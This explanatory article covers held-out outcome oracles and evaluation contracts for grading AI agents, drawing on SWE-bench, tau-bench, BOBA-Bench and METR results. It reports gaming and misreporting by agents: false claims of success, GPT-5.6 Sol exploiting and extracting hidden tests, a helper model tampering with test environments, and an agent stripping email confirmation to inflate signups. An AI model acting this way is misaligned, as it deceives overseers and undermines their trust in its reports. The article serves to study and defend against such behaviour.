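# Held-out outcome oracles for AI agent tasks, and why an agent's self-checks should not overrule them

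## What it means to grade an agent's outcome

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. Agents usually check their own work as they go and finish by stating whether they succeeded. A held-out outcome oracle is a separate check that evaluators write before the run and keep where the agent cannot reach it. After the run, they apply it to what the agent left behind, such as files, a database or a web page. Well-known benchmarks for coding agents and browser agents work roughly this way. If the two checks disagree, evaluators have to decide which one counts.

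### A login that ended in a logout

A small experiment from 2026 shows such a disagreement. An independent developer had a browser agent log in to a practice website. Before any run, the developer defined success as the page showing a "Logout" link in place of the earlier "Login" link after the agent had stopped. The agent never saw this condition.

In one failed run, an agent using Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, took four steps. It typed the username, typed the password and clicked the login button, which logged it in. It then correctly stated that a Logout link on the page is evidence of a successful login, but gave this as its reason for clicking the link, which logged it out. Its closing statement cited the Login link now on the page as the sign that it had logged in. No error message appeared at any point. The check returned a failure because the final page had no Logout link.

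This happened in 34 of 89 runs. The rate varied from 10% in one session to 60% in another, with the same code and prompt. The developer also ran two other models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times on each of four tasks, for 160 runs in total. Both models passed the login task every time, but in 91 of the 160 runs the agent failed and reported success. Those 91 included nearly all the runs on a counting task and on a task with changing page controls, and 14 of 40 on a deletion task. Five more runs hit the step limit without reaching a conclusion, and none of the 160 ended with the agent reporting that it had failed.

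Agents do sometimes report their failures, though. In a separate condition, the developer ended the session halfway through the login by clearing the cookies and reloading the page. Mistral Small detected that the login page had come back and accurately reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. An obvious failure like this seems easier for an agent to report than a subtle one.

One developer wrote the test software, ran it, found five measurement errors in it and wrote up the results, which nobody has replicated. The company that served Llama-3.3-70B has since withdrawn it, so the headline rate can't be checked on the original setup, though the model's weights are public and a rerun elsewhere is possible in principle. None of the three models is close to the frontier of 2026. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about agents in general, but the case shows clearly how an agent can inspect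 its work, reason correctly about what it sees, and still leave the task undone.

### Outcomes, checks and reports

The outcome is the state of the world when the agent stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The message is part of the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, likewise checks for an online order in the shop's back end, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order exists there.

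An outcome check depends only on the state at the end of the task. The login agent read the page correctly after its third step, but what it saw was out of date one click later.

An outcome check also gives credit for luck. In three runs of the login experiment, the agent again tried to click the Logout link, but an overlay that the developer had placed on the page blocked the click, and those runs counted as successes. When the developer put three decoy links above the Logout link, the agent had no failures in 26 runs. The agent hadn't changed, but the link had moved out of the position the agent tended to click. Anyone who wants to know why a run succeeded therefore still has to read the transcript.

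A self-check is any test, inspection or review that the agent runs on its own work during the task. Examples are the glance at the Logout link and a coding agent running tests it wrote itself. A self-report is the agent's closing statement about whether it succeeded. The two are different, though people often treat them as one. An agent can report success without having checked anything, or after a check that failed.

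The outcome oracle, or oracle, is the check that decides whether the outcome satisfies the task. It may be a script, a second language model working from a list of criteria, or a person. Anthropic calls this logic a "grader". An oracle can be wrong. For instance, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

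A held-out oracle is unavailable to the agent, and to anyone tuning the agent, until the agent has submitted its work. The condition covers developers because a developer who keeps adjusting an agent's instructions until the score goes up is fitting the agent to the oracle, even if the agent never reads it.

### Where the word "oracle" comes from

The term "oracle" comes from software testing. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones for the system under test, and traces the term to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a 1981 survey, Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking test output, in a passage that the software-testing site DevelopSense reproduces. It could be a table, values worked out by hand, or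 an informal description of what the program should do.

It is often hard to find a usable oracle. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) considers programs for which no practical oracle exists. If a program computes a number nobody yet knows, for example, there is nothing to compare its answer with. Many agent tasks have some of this difficulty. Two competent readers may disagree about whether a market report is good, though it is easy to check whether a reservation is in a database.

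Howden's oracle is external to the program, but his description does not require it to be secret. Secrecy mattered little for ordinary programs, since a sorting routine runs the same way whether or not its test file is in the next folder. An agent, however, can open the file, read what the test expects and write code that produces exactly that. An oracle for agent tasks must therefore be held out as well as external.

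### Hidden tests for a bug fix

Software projects had been producing usable oracles for years before anyone used them to test language models. When a developer repairs a bug in an open-source project, the pull request (the proposed change) often includes new tests to show that the bug is gone. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the test files and ran without installation problems. The model under test gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, but not the new tests.

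Each patch is graded on two lists of tests. Jimenez and colleagues made the lists by running the relevant test files on the old code, then again with the developer's own fix applied. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so they check whether the reported bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and are meant to catch patches that break something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch counts as a solution only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure.

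One example in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) is small enough to follow through. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function called `kernS` that turns a piece of text into an algebraic expression. A user reported that it crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The pull request that repaired it added this line to the tests:

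`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The test is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code, where the call crashes, and passes on the repaired code, where the function returns the right expression. Tests of unrelated SymPy behaviour that pass on both versions are pass-to-pass tests.

Suppose an agent patches the function so that it returns nothing where it used to crash. The agent checks its work by rerunning the user's example, sees no error and reports the bug as fixed. But the hidden test fails because it compares the returned value with the expected expression, and the function returned no value. Another bad patch might handle this input correctly but break a different function. In that case the fail-to-pass test passes and a pass-to-pass test fails, a result that Jimenez and colleagues call "Breaking Resolved". An agent that tries only the example in the bug report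 can't distinguish this result from a full solution.

The developer's original repair is the reference solution, a known correct solution used to validate the oracle. If it passes, the task is solvable and the oracle accepts at least one right answer. The agent's patch doesn't have to resemble it, because the tests check behaviour and any patch that behaves correctly should pass, but OpenAI found one hidden test that required the exact wording of a warning the issue had never mentioned. Some benchmarks also use "oracle" in ways that differ from Howden's sense. Some call the reference solution the "oracle solution", and Jimenez and colleagues use "oracle" for a setting in which the model receives the files that the reference solution edits.

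When SWE-bench came out, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The design spread quickly. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists successors that cover Java and other languages, issues that include images, and longer tasks. Scores have since risen a lot. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, one of the harder successors, frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection screened by human reviewers. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Hiding the tests from the agent during a run is evidently not enough if the model has seen them before.

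### When the two verdicts differ

A self-check and an oracle each pass or fail the work, which gives four combinations.

| | Oracle passes | Oracle fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-check passes** | Agreed success | Disputed: the self-check accepted wrong work, or the oracle rejected right work |
| **Self-check fails** | The agent rejected right work, or the oracle accepted wrong work | Agreed failure |

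The top-right cell is the disputed one. The `kernS` patch that returns nothing belongs there, and so does the logout run if the agent's last look at the page counts as a self-check. The bottom-left cell causes less trouble in practice, because an agent that doubts its work will normally keep going or say so. Even when the two checks agree, both may have missed the same bug.

A check produces a false pass when it accepts wrong work and a false failure when it rejects right work. Software testers have long accepted that oracles do both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics that are useful for making decisions but sometimes misleading. Barr and colleagues formalize this with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle G that always gives the right answer. A real check D is sound if everything it passes is right (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it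 passes everything that is right (G(a) implies D(a)). They add that an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

In the disputed cell, the self-check S passes and the oracle O fails, so S(a) is true and O(a) is false. If the self-check is sound, the work is right and the oracle has produced a false failure. If the oracle is complete, the work is wrong and the self-check has produced a false pass. Both conditions can't hold, because S(a) would then imply G(a), G(a) would imply O(a), and the cell would be empty. So for each run in the cell, at least one of the two checks is wrong.

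When an oracle fails work that the agent's self-check passed, what matters is the oracle's completeness, meaning whether it accepts all correct work. Its soundness, or whether it rejects all incorrect work, does not matter in this case. Hidden tests that miss many bugs may still be trustworthy when they fail a patch. Overly strict tests are more worrying because they reject good work, so an agent whose self-check passed may be right to object. The self-check should be judged by how often it passes incorrect work.

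In practice, nobody has access to G. People have to record a result using the agent's own check and an oracle, which is a check somebody fixed beforehand. If the oracle fails the run but they record a success because the self-check passed, that is an override. It may correct a bad test, or it may record the logout run as a successful login. Which verdict should stand when the two conflict, and why?

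## How a held-out oracle is built and isolated from the agent

An oracle that checks the wrong thing gives wrong verdicts even if it is well hidden from the agent, and an oracle that the agent can edit is hardly better than a self-check. Whether an oracle should overrule the agent's self-check therefore depends partly on how it was built and isolated from the agent.

### What different oracles read

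Hidden tests like those of SWE-bench run the agent's code, and hidden checks also suit other command-line work. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents 37,484 generated tasks in areas such as system administration and data processing. Each task has a private verifier that inspects the agent's workspace after the agent has stopped. The verifier doesn't check which commands the agent ran, so different valid solutions can all pass.

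A customer-service agent that writes no code can still be checked by the records it changes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has agents talk to a simulated customer and gives them tools to read and change a shop's or an airline's database. When the conversation ends, a script compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The customer will take whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. A correct agent makes a single change to the database, the return of the bottle, and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is a product:

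r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required figures and 0 otherwise. The agent can look up anything and word its messages in any way.

Comparing the result with a single target works only if the task has a single correct outcome. If the customer's instructions don't name a payment method, the simulated customer may pick a different one each time, and the comparison will sometimes fail an agent that acted correctly. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examining every task that the model rarely or never completed.

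The final database still doesn't show whether the customer confirmed a return, which the shop's policy requires beforehand. An agent that skips this step leaves the same database and scores 1. Some benchmarks check more than the target records. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox checks for milestones during the task and for forbidden events, which could in principle include an unconfirmed return. AppWorld's tests on the final state also check for unintended changes.

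Another option is to read a log. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ContractBench*, test whether agents can handle values such as download links and login tokens, which expire and which the agent must pass on unaltered. Suppose a server issues a value *o* at time *t* with a lifetime *L*, and the agent sends back *o′* at time *t′*. The agent succeeds if

t ≤ t′ < t + L and h(o′) = h(o)

where *h* is SHA-256, a function that gives any text a practically unique fingerprint. If the task involves several values, all of them must meet both conditions. The validator takes everything it needs from the server's record of requests and never reads the agent's own account.

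Some tasks have no right answer to compare with. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Park and Choi had an agent edit a web app's signup pages to maximize signups. Their oracle measures four properties of the deployed pages: whether there is a clear button to click, page size, the number of signup steps and text length. A formula with fixed weights turns these into a probability that a visitor signs up, and a simulator applies this probability to a fixed group of artificial visitors. The visitors' random numbers stay the same from one cycle to the next, so luck can't make a worse page look better.

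In machine-learning research, the outcome is often a score on private data. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes agents that try to beat published baselines on scientific benchmarks without access to the test data. A second agent computes the score with the benchmark's standard evaluator, and a third checks the record of each run for signs of gaming.

### Keeping the check separate from the agent

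Someone other than the agent should write the check. An agent that misreads a task will probably write tests with the same misreading, which its code will then pass, much as the `kernS` patch that returned nothing passed the agent's own check. The SWE-bench tests avoid this because the project's developers wrote them. *Automating ML for Science* applies the same principle by excluding agent-written scoring code from the final score.

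The agent should also be unable to read the check or anything else that would reveal the answer, such as a reference solution, a target database or a later version of the same software. In ContractBench, the agent sees only the written instructions and the server's responses, while the validator and the task settings file stay hidden. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that when agents working on a benchmark attacked the company Hugging Face, they seemed to be looking for how the scorer worked more than for the answers.

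An agent can still change a hidden test or something the test depends on. For example, an agent tidying up a project may rename a test file, making a failing test disappear from the results. Oracle builders therefore restore the tests from a frozen copy before grading and count a missing test as a failure.

Running the hidden tests on the machine where the agent worked can also cause problems, because the tests then use the libraries and settings the agent left there. Harbor (2026), a software framework that both Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use to run agent tasks, now offers a second sandbox for the check. Task authors list the files to copy across, and the verifier can access only those files. They can also install the verifier's software in advance to avoid failures caused by a bad download. But processes running in the first sandbox don't carry over to the second, so a task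 such as starting a web server and leaving it running needs a different arrangement.

Evaluators should also separate the oracle from the agent's run in time. They should fix the check before the run, since a check written after seeing the work can easily be a description of that work. They should apply it only after the agent has stopped, because an earlier check can give a different result. The login agent from the 2026 experiment, for example, would have passed a check after its third step. If the agent learns the verdict and tries again, it also learns something about the oracle, so the oracle becomes less independent with every round.

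### BOBA-Bench

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) needed all of these separations at once for *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, their study of what happens when a coding agent works through a long series of requests and nobody checks its work in between. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects.

They went through each project's history and grouped consecutive changes until a group touched both tests and source code. The changed tests became the hidden tests, and everything else in the group became the reference solution. They then ran the full test suite three times with the new tests on the old code, and three more times after adding the developers' change. They kept a group only if it contained at least one fail-to-pass test. Repeating the runs let them exclude flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on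 others without any change to the code.

Claude Opus models, or GLM-5.2 during outages, then wrote the instructions for each request. They based this specification on the hidden tests, used the developers' messages and issue reports as weak hints, and never saw the reference solution. They were prompted to describe exactly the behaviour that the tests check, name the functions that the tests call, and not mention the tests themselves.

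A specification written this way can still leave something out, so three models from different companies (GLM-5.2, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6) compared every specification with its hidden tests and judged whether it gave a competent engineer enough to pass them. All three had to accept the same wording, which they did for about 75% of the specifications in the first round. Models rewrote the rest and sent them back for review, and Cuadron and Gupta discarded the 62 still in dispute. Finally, the developers' patches had to pass every hidden test at all 20 stages of a chain.

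During a run, the agent works in a container, a closed-off software environment, without a network connection. The project's full history includes the developers' solutions to later requests, so the agent's copy must contain only the earlier history. Git, the program that stores this history, can keep deleted material for a while, so Cuadron and Gupta rebuilt the store from scratch with only the earlier part. They also reset the version numbers of installed software, which would have revealed the later release.

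When the agent submits its work on a request, only its committed git history passes to a second container, where the grader keeps the hidden tests. The grader starts from a fresh copy of the environment and runs the agent's code without administrator rights. It counts a test as passed only if the test ran and passed, so skipped and deleted tests are failures. The agent never learns the result. The next request arrives in a new conversation, on top of whatever code the agent left.

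After request *k*, the grader runs the hidden tests for requests 1 to *k*. Later requests sometimes replace earlier behaviour on purpose, a problem that single-task benchmarks don't have. By the last stage, the developers' own code fails about a quarter of the earlier fail-to-pass tests. The grader records the results of these tests but doesn't require a pass, since an agent that followed its instructions would fail them too.

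Cuadron and Gupta added the second container after finding a flaw in how they checked environments. When they replayed the developers' patches in 397 environments, 172 failed at first. GPT-5.6 repaired 167 of these. It could edit only the file that builds the environment, and a repair counted as successful if the developers' patches then passed. But this check ran inside the repaired environment, where other code could alter the results. An audit later found such code in some of the repaired environments. In some cases, it turned a pass on the unpatched code into a failure, which made an ordinary test look like a fail-to-pass test. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 environments that the audit had flagged and moved the grader into the second container.

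A model helping to build the benchmark tampered with the results to make a check pass. None of the agents under evaluation were involved. The case shows that a passing reference solution is poor evidence if the environment under test can change the report.

Even complete separation of the oracle from the agent can't prevent a program from recognising particular inputs and treating them specially, and a test that only runs the program can't always tell this from a real solution. After the runs, Cuadron and Gupta scanned 26,355 records of agents at work on these chains and confirmed no case in which an agent had defeated the grader. This is reassuring, but the scan could have missed methods they didn't think to look for.

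### The signup page and its canary

Unlike Cuadron and Gupta, Park and Choi could not cut their agent off from the network, because it reached its language model over the internet. Instead, they put the agent and the oracle in separate containers on two networks with no route between them. The containers share only the storage that holds the signup pages, which the oracle can read but not change. The record of simulated signups stays inside the oracle's container.

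Networks are easy to misconfigure, so Park and Choi test the barrier at the start of every run. The oracle's container serves a secret string, called a canary, on its own network. The host computer, which controls the experiment, must first be able to fetch the string. The agent's container must then be unable to fetch it from the exact address or find the oracle's records in its own file system. The run doesn't start unless all of these conditions are met. In every cycle, a scan searches the agent's output and files for the string and stops the experiment if it finds it. The scan never found the string.

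The test would show little without the host's successful attempt. If only the agent tried to connect and failed, the server might have been down.

The canary shows that the agent couldn't read the oracle's records, but not how much it learned about the oracle in other ways. In the condition where the oracle decides which edits to keep, the agent learns after each cycle how much signups rose or fell, and it can use this in its next attempt. Park and Choi also ran a version that returned only the decision to accept or reject. In both versions, the oracle is held out within each cycle, but some information about it reaches the agent between cycles.

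Park and Choi call their oracle unfakeable in principle. Nothing the agent writes about its work affects the count, but the agent can still raise the count without serving its purpose. In one cycle, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, and signups rose. A real company might have ended up with a list of fake addresses. The isolation worked as planned, but the oracle still rewarded a doubtful change because it measured only signups.

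### Testing the oracle before using it

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a rigorous evaluation. Task validity means an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the evaluators want to measure. Outcome validity means the check passes if and only if the agent has succeeded. In the notation of Barr and colleagues, outcome validity is O(a) ⇔ G(a), so the oracle must be both sound and complete. Builders can't achieve this for most tasks, but they can test the oracle on work whose quality they already know.

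For the `kernS` bug, the oracle's builders would run the hidden tests on several versions of the code. The old code, which crashes, and the patch that returns nothing must both fail. The developer's repair must pass, and so must a differently written repair that returns the same expression. Each version must get the same result on a second run.

If the starting state passes the oracle, an agent can succeed by doing nothing. If the reference solution fails, either the task is impossible or the oracle is broken, and no agent's score is meaningful. ContractBench checks its reference solutions thoroughly. Each of its 33 tasks has a reference solution that makes the correct series of requests. A number called a seed determines everything random in a task, such as the content of the tokens and small variations in timing. Wang and colleagues ran every reference solution with 10 seeds, and all 330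 runs passed. A simulated clock controls the time in these runs, so a slow computer can't make a valid link expire.

The 330 runs show that the tasks are solvable and that the validator accepts the intended solution under varied conditions. They can't show whether the validator accepts other correct solutions or rejects wrong ones, because every run used the intended one.

When a self-check disagrees with the oracle, the oracle's completeness matters most, meaning whether it accepts correct solutions other than the reference. Cuadron and Gupta have better evidence of this, because they had two models attempt the requests from the specifications alone, up to eight times each. For 78% of the requests that ended up in the benchmark, at least one model wrote new code that passed the hidden tests.

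Neither model ever solved another 20% of the requests, which might have been unfair or just difficult. The agents in the main evaluation later passed these almost as often as the rest, with a gap of 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points depending on the model. This suggests that most were fair by then, although many specifications had been rewritten in the meantime in response to the three reviewing models.

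Even this missed some bad tests. After the evaluation, Cuadron and Gupta found 14 chains in which a model failed a hidden test when it built on its own earlier code but passed the same test when it built on the developers' code. These tests depended on details of the developers' earlier code that the specification didn't mention, so they removed all 14 chains. Removing tasks after seeing the results can make the results look better, but Cuadron and Gupta disclose the removal and give the rule they used.

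Known wrong answers test whether the oracle rejects bad work. Cuadron and Gupta submitted 20 kinds of deliberately bad work to their grader, including renamed tests and tampered histories, and all 20 scored 0. Five harmless variations, such as a stray settings file next to a correct solution, scored 1. They also dropped any task that failed a check and then passed when they ran it again, because they took this as proof that the task was unreliable.

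In total, they dropped 159 of 439 candidate chains, more than a third.

| Why Cuadron and Gupta dropped chains | Chains |
|---|---|
| Disputed specifications, malformed or blocked chains, and losses when they regrouped the rest | 42 |
| Environments that manipulated test results | 32 |
| Flaws in the specification text, reference patches that touched test files, or repaired environments that nobody could rebuild | 27 |
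| Failure in the first trial with two containers | 20 |
| Reference patches that failed or didn't apply, and packaging errors | 17 |
| Tests that presupposed the developers' own earlier code | 14 |
| Different results from identical runs | 4 |
| Grading that took more than 30 minutes | 2 |
| A test that failed under the final grader | 1 |

All of these chains came from real projects whose developers had written and used the tests. Even a working test suite evidently needs a lot of checking before it can serve as an oracle for someone else's code.

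### What isolation costs

Hidden tests can require something the instructions leave out, like the warning text that OpenAI found. An agent that can't see the tests has only the instructions to work from, so it can do careful work and still be wrongly marked as failing.

Li and colleagues accept a task only if it is fair, meaning that everything the verifier checks is either stated in the instructions or something the agent can work out from the files in the workspace. They call this requirement contract validity and reject any task plan that puts necessary information only in the private tests.

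The oracle's scoring method can stay hidden without making the task unfair, as long as the agent knows, or can find out, what counts as success. In τ-bench, the agent can't see the customer's instructions, but it can ask the customer questions and read the shop's policy at any time. Park and Choi's agent knows that the goal is more signups but not how much each property of the page counts, much like a real web designer.

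BOBA-Bench makes its tests fair by deriving the instructions from them, but the models that wrote and reviewed the specifications had all seen the hidden tests. A reviewer who knows what a test expects may read that into a vague sentence, and three reviewers may all make the same mistake. No person has yet checked a sample of the specifications, though Cuadron and Gupta have planned a review of 80 requests by people who will not see the developers' solutions or the agents' results. The method also limits the task to what the tests cover, so the score does not reflect the code's readability or the user's wishes.

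Somebody also has to build the second environment and keep it running, and Park and Choi point out that a measure made for one service can't simply be reused for another. They consider the effort unjustified for short or one-off jobs, and for jobs where the record of the agent's work already shows whether it succeeded. A strict oracle can also block useful work. Theirs keeps an edit only if signups rise, so it rejects a code cleanup that leaves signups unchanged, even if the next improvement depends on that cleanup.

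## What an evaluation contract fixes before the run

An evaluation contract is a written statement, frozen before the run, of what counts as success, what evidence will be used to judge it, and who decides. Even when the oracle is well hidden, people can still dispute a result. An agent may finish the right work a minute after the deadline, or pass the hidden tests because it found a way to read them. Without a contract that covers these cases, whoever decides will be tempted to pick the rule that gives the result they hoped for.

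### How much one rule can change

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

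| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the largest is more than 20 times the smallest. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. When the model cheats on an attempt, the result doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, and dropping those attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. A rule fixed in advance stops people from choosing the figure they like, but it can't supply the missing data.

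METR also believes the wording of a task's instructions affects how often models cheat, so a ban on cheating should appear in the instructions as well as in the scoring rules.

### What counts as success, and when

The success condition turns a request into something that a person or program can check. Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, gives the example of an agent that reports a successful refund. The request "refund the customer" doesn't specify that the money must move exactly once, or that the agent may change only the authorised order. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) describes a contract for paying an invoice that fixes the amount, the currency and the link between the invoice and the right payee. Under that contract, paying a similar sum to someone else counts as a failure.

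Anything the condition leaves out goes unchecked. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, had agents copy a file to a named storage site. Their condition compares the number of bytes at the site with the expected number, so a corrupted file of the right length would pass. They point out that a checksum, which could detect the damage, counts only if the condition includes it.

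A contract also needs to list what counts as evidence. Otherwise, one side may cite a confirmation message and the other the database. Orzechowski and colleagues use a program outside the agent's session that reads the storage service directly, and they don't accept the agent's report as evidence. In some of their runs, the agent gave a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request without showing a fault, but the file never reached the site.

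*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that play Minecraft, separates a task's instruction, sources of evidence and end condition. In the coal task, the instruction tells the agent to find coal. The evidence comes from a sensor that identifies the block in the player's line of sight and from a grid of the blocks around the player. The task ends when coal ore appears in either one. Keeping these apart makes mistakes easier to spot. For example, the game distinguishes between carrying a sword and holding it, so the end condition for making a stone sword accepts both. If it checked only the inventory, an agent holding the sword could fail.

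An evaluation contract also fixes when grading happens. Song and colleagues check the condition before the agent's first action and after every later one, and they pass the task as soon as the condition holds. Orzechowski and colleagues check the storage service every 3 seconds for 30 seconds. If the file arrives after that, the attempt counts as a violation, even if the final state is good.

Both rules accept a result that lasted only briefly, as the browser agent's login did. That may be fine for a crafting task, where the agent is meant to use up the planks it has just made. If the user needs the result to last, evaluators should grade the final state.

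### Protected state, scoring and repeated attempts

An agent can do what the user asked but damage something else. Evaluators can rule this out by listing what the agent may edit and what must stay the same, but many benchmarks do little of this. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, 45 of the 555 tasks check that protected records are unchanged. The contracts in *Ego2World* (2026), a benchmark of simulated cooking tasks, have a place for protected conditions, but the list is empty in all 105 tasks used to compare agents.

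Evaluators must also decide which checks are mandatory and which only add points. If a report's style and its totals both earn points, good prose can make up for a wrong total. *CRM-Agent-Bench* avoids this by requiring every check in the contract to pass. In some tasks, a language model judges the wording of the agent's replies, but that judgment can't override a failed check on the records.

The contract should limit the number of attempts and state whether the first, best or average result counts, because an agent that succeeds half the time has a 7 in 8 chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Orzechowski and colleagues allow up to three rounds of recovery after a missed deadline, but keep the original violation on record. *eval* (2026), an open-source package for testing coding agents, runs each task several times because its developers saw the same model pass once and fail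 the next time. It reports the pass rate with a margin of error, so seven passes in ten runs give a 95% interval of about 40% to 89%.

### Why a run can be invalid

Besides pass and fail, evaluators need a third verdict, invalid, for runs that leave no usable evidence either way. For example, the server holding the agent's files might crash before grading. Recording a failure would blame the agent for the crash, while relying on the agent's closing statement could let it pass without any evidence that it did the work.

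Suppose an agent completes 100 runs, of which 60 pass, 20 fail and 20 are invalid, and it reports success in all 20 invalid runs. The pass rate is 60% if evaluators count the invalid runs as failures, 80% if they accept the agent's reports, and 75% (60 out of 80) if they exclude those runs. The 75% figure could still be biased if invalid runs were more common on difficult tasks, so evaluators should publish the number of invalid runs next to it.

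Orzechowski and colleagues use a similar verdict, "NotDetermined", when their program can't read enough evidence. A failed reading never counts as success. *Ego2World* labels missing evidence "unknown" but counts it as a failure. This guards against false passes, but an agent can fail because of a gap in the records.

Gao distinguishes between runs that broke off and runs that finished without a clear answer. Of 32 runs, 30 finished, and of those 23 met the contract, 2 violated it and 5 remained unresolved. The unresolved runs came from a task in which the agent had to ask a question to learn which document to produce. Nobody answered, and without a reply the contract did not define the correct document. A simpler check for the finished document alone marked all five runs as failures. The pass rate is therefore between 23/30 (77%) and 28/30 (93%), depending on whether the unresolved runs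 count as failures or passes.

The other two runs stopped when an agent reused a request key with different contents, causing a software conflict. Gao kept both on record and didn't replace them. Whether such a run should be invalid is debatable, since the agent's own request caused the conflict.

A loose definition of "invalid" would let an agent avoid a failing verdict by breaking its environment. *WorkRover* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for building training tasks, reserves the "invalid" verdict for infrastructure faults that prevent evaluation. If the infrastructure works but a required file is missing, the agent has failed. Evaluators also need a way to tell whether the agent caused a fault, such as a server log that it can't edit.

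### Whose verdict stands

Under the precedence rule, the oracle's verdict is the result of the run. Evaluators record the agent's self-report, but it can't change the result. If someone disputes the verdict, a person or group named in the contract before the run decides the case.

The *eval* package implements the first half of this rule. Its grader receives the agent's own result, and the documentation tells developers to "read it, never trust it as the verdict". The package also counts the runs that the agent claimed to have finished but the oracle marked as failed. Without the self-reports, evaluators couldn't calculate this number or know which failures were worth a second look.

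Under this rule, an adjudicator may still find that a hidden test rejected good work, but the finding has to come from examining the evidence, not from the agent's confidence. The contract should name the adjudicator before the run, because otherwise the side that dislikes the result can look for a sympathetic one. The original verdict should remain visible after a correction. Similarly, in Gao, when the evidence behind an old assessment turns out to be damaged or out of date, the assessment can no longer support a current report, but its record stays unchanged.

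### How WorkRover builds and freezes a contract

He et al. generate office tasks for training AI agents, such as combining several spreadsheets into a report. AI agents also do much of the work of building these tasks, so the order of the construction steps matters.

Building a task begins with a starting workspace and an instruction that gives the goal, materials and limits. A separate agent then does the task from scratch, and the workspace it leaves becomes the reference state, the counterpart of a reference solution.

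The contract comes from the instruction and from what an agent can see in the workspace. Before anyone inspects the reference state, He and colleagues fix the contract's criteria. Otherwise, the criteria could pick up accidental features of that one solution, such as a file name or column order, and reject other correct work. The contract lists the expected outcomes, allowed edits, protected state, critical criteria and admissible evidence.

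Next, He and colleagues tie each criterion to particular evidence in the files, the applications or the changes between the starting and final states. Song and colleagues do much the same in Minecraft, but He and colleagues also limit what the agent may change. Programs check whatever they can, and a language model judges the rest from a fixed set of evidence. The model has no access to live tools and must cite that evidence or abstain.

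The verifier then combines the scores:

S = Σ wₖpₖ

The run passes if and only if S ≥ τ and G = 1

Here pₖ is the score on criterion *k*, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The threshold τ is the lowest passing score. G is 1 if every critical criterion reaches its own threshold and the checks on integrity, protected state and safety all pass, and 0 otherwise.

One proposed task is to compare the number of one-person households in 2020, 2030 and 2050 using two source workbooks, which must stay unchanged. An agent might produce a perfect comparison but save it over one of the sources. Its score S could still be 1, but G would be 0 and the run would fail.

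He and colleagues then calibrate the verifier on known cases. It must reject the untouched starting workspace and results that break the contract, and it must accept the reference state and correct solutions obtained independently. If it gets a case wrong, they can repair the verifier or other parts of the task, but not the contract. Without that restriction, the easiest repair might be to change what the task demands. In their comparison of repair methods, regenerating everything changed the intended task in 14.3% of cases, compared with 1.3% for their method. Their method also tries to change as few parts as possible, so the difference can't be attributed to the fixed contract alone.

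Finally, they freeze the verifier and test it once on separate cases. If it fails, they reject the task and give the construction agents no feedback, so the agents can't fit the verifier to those cases.

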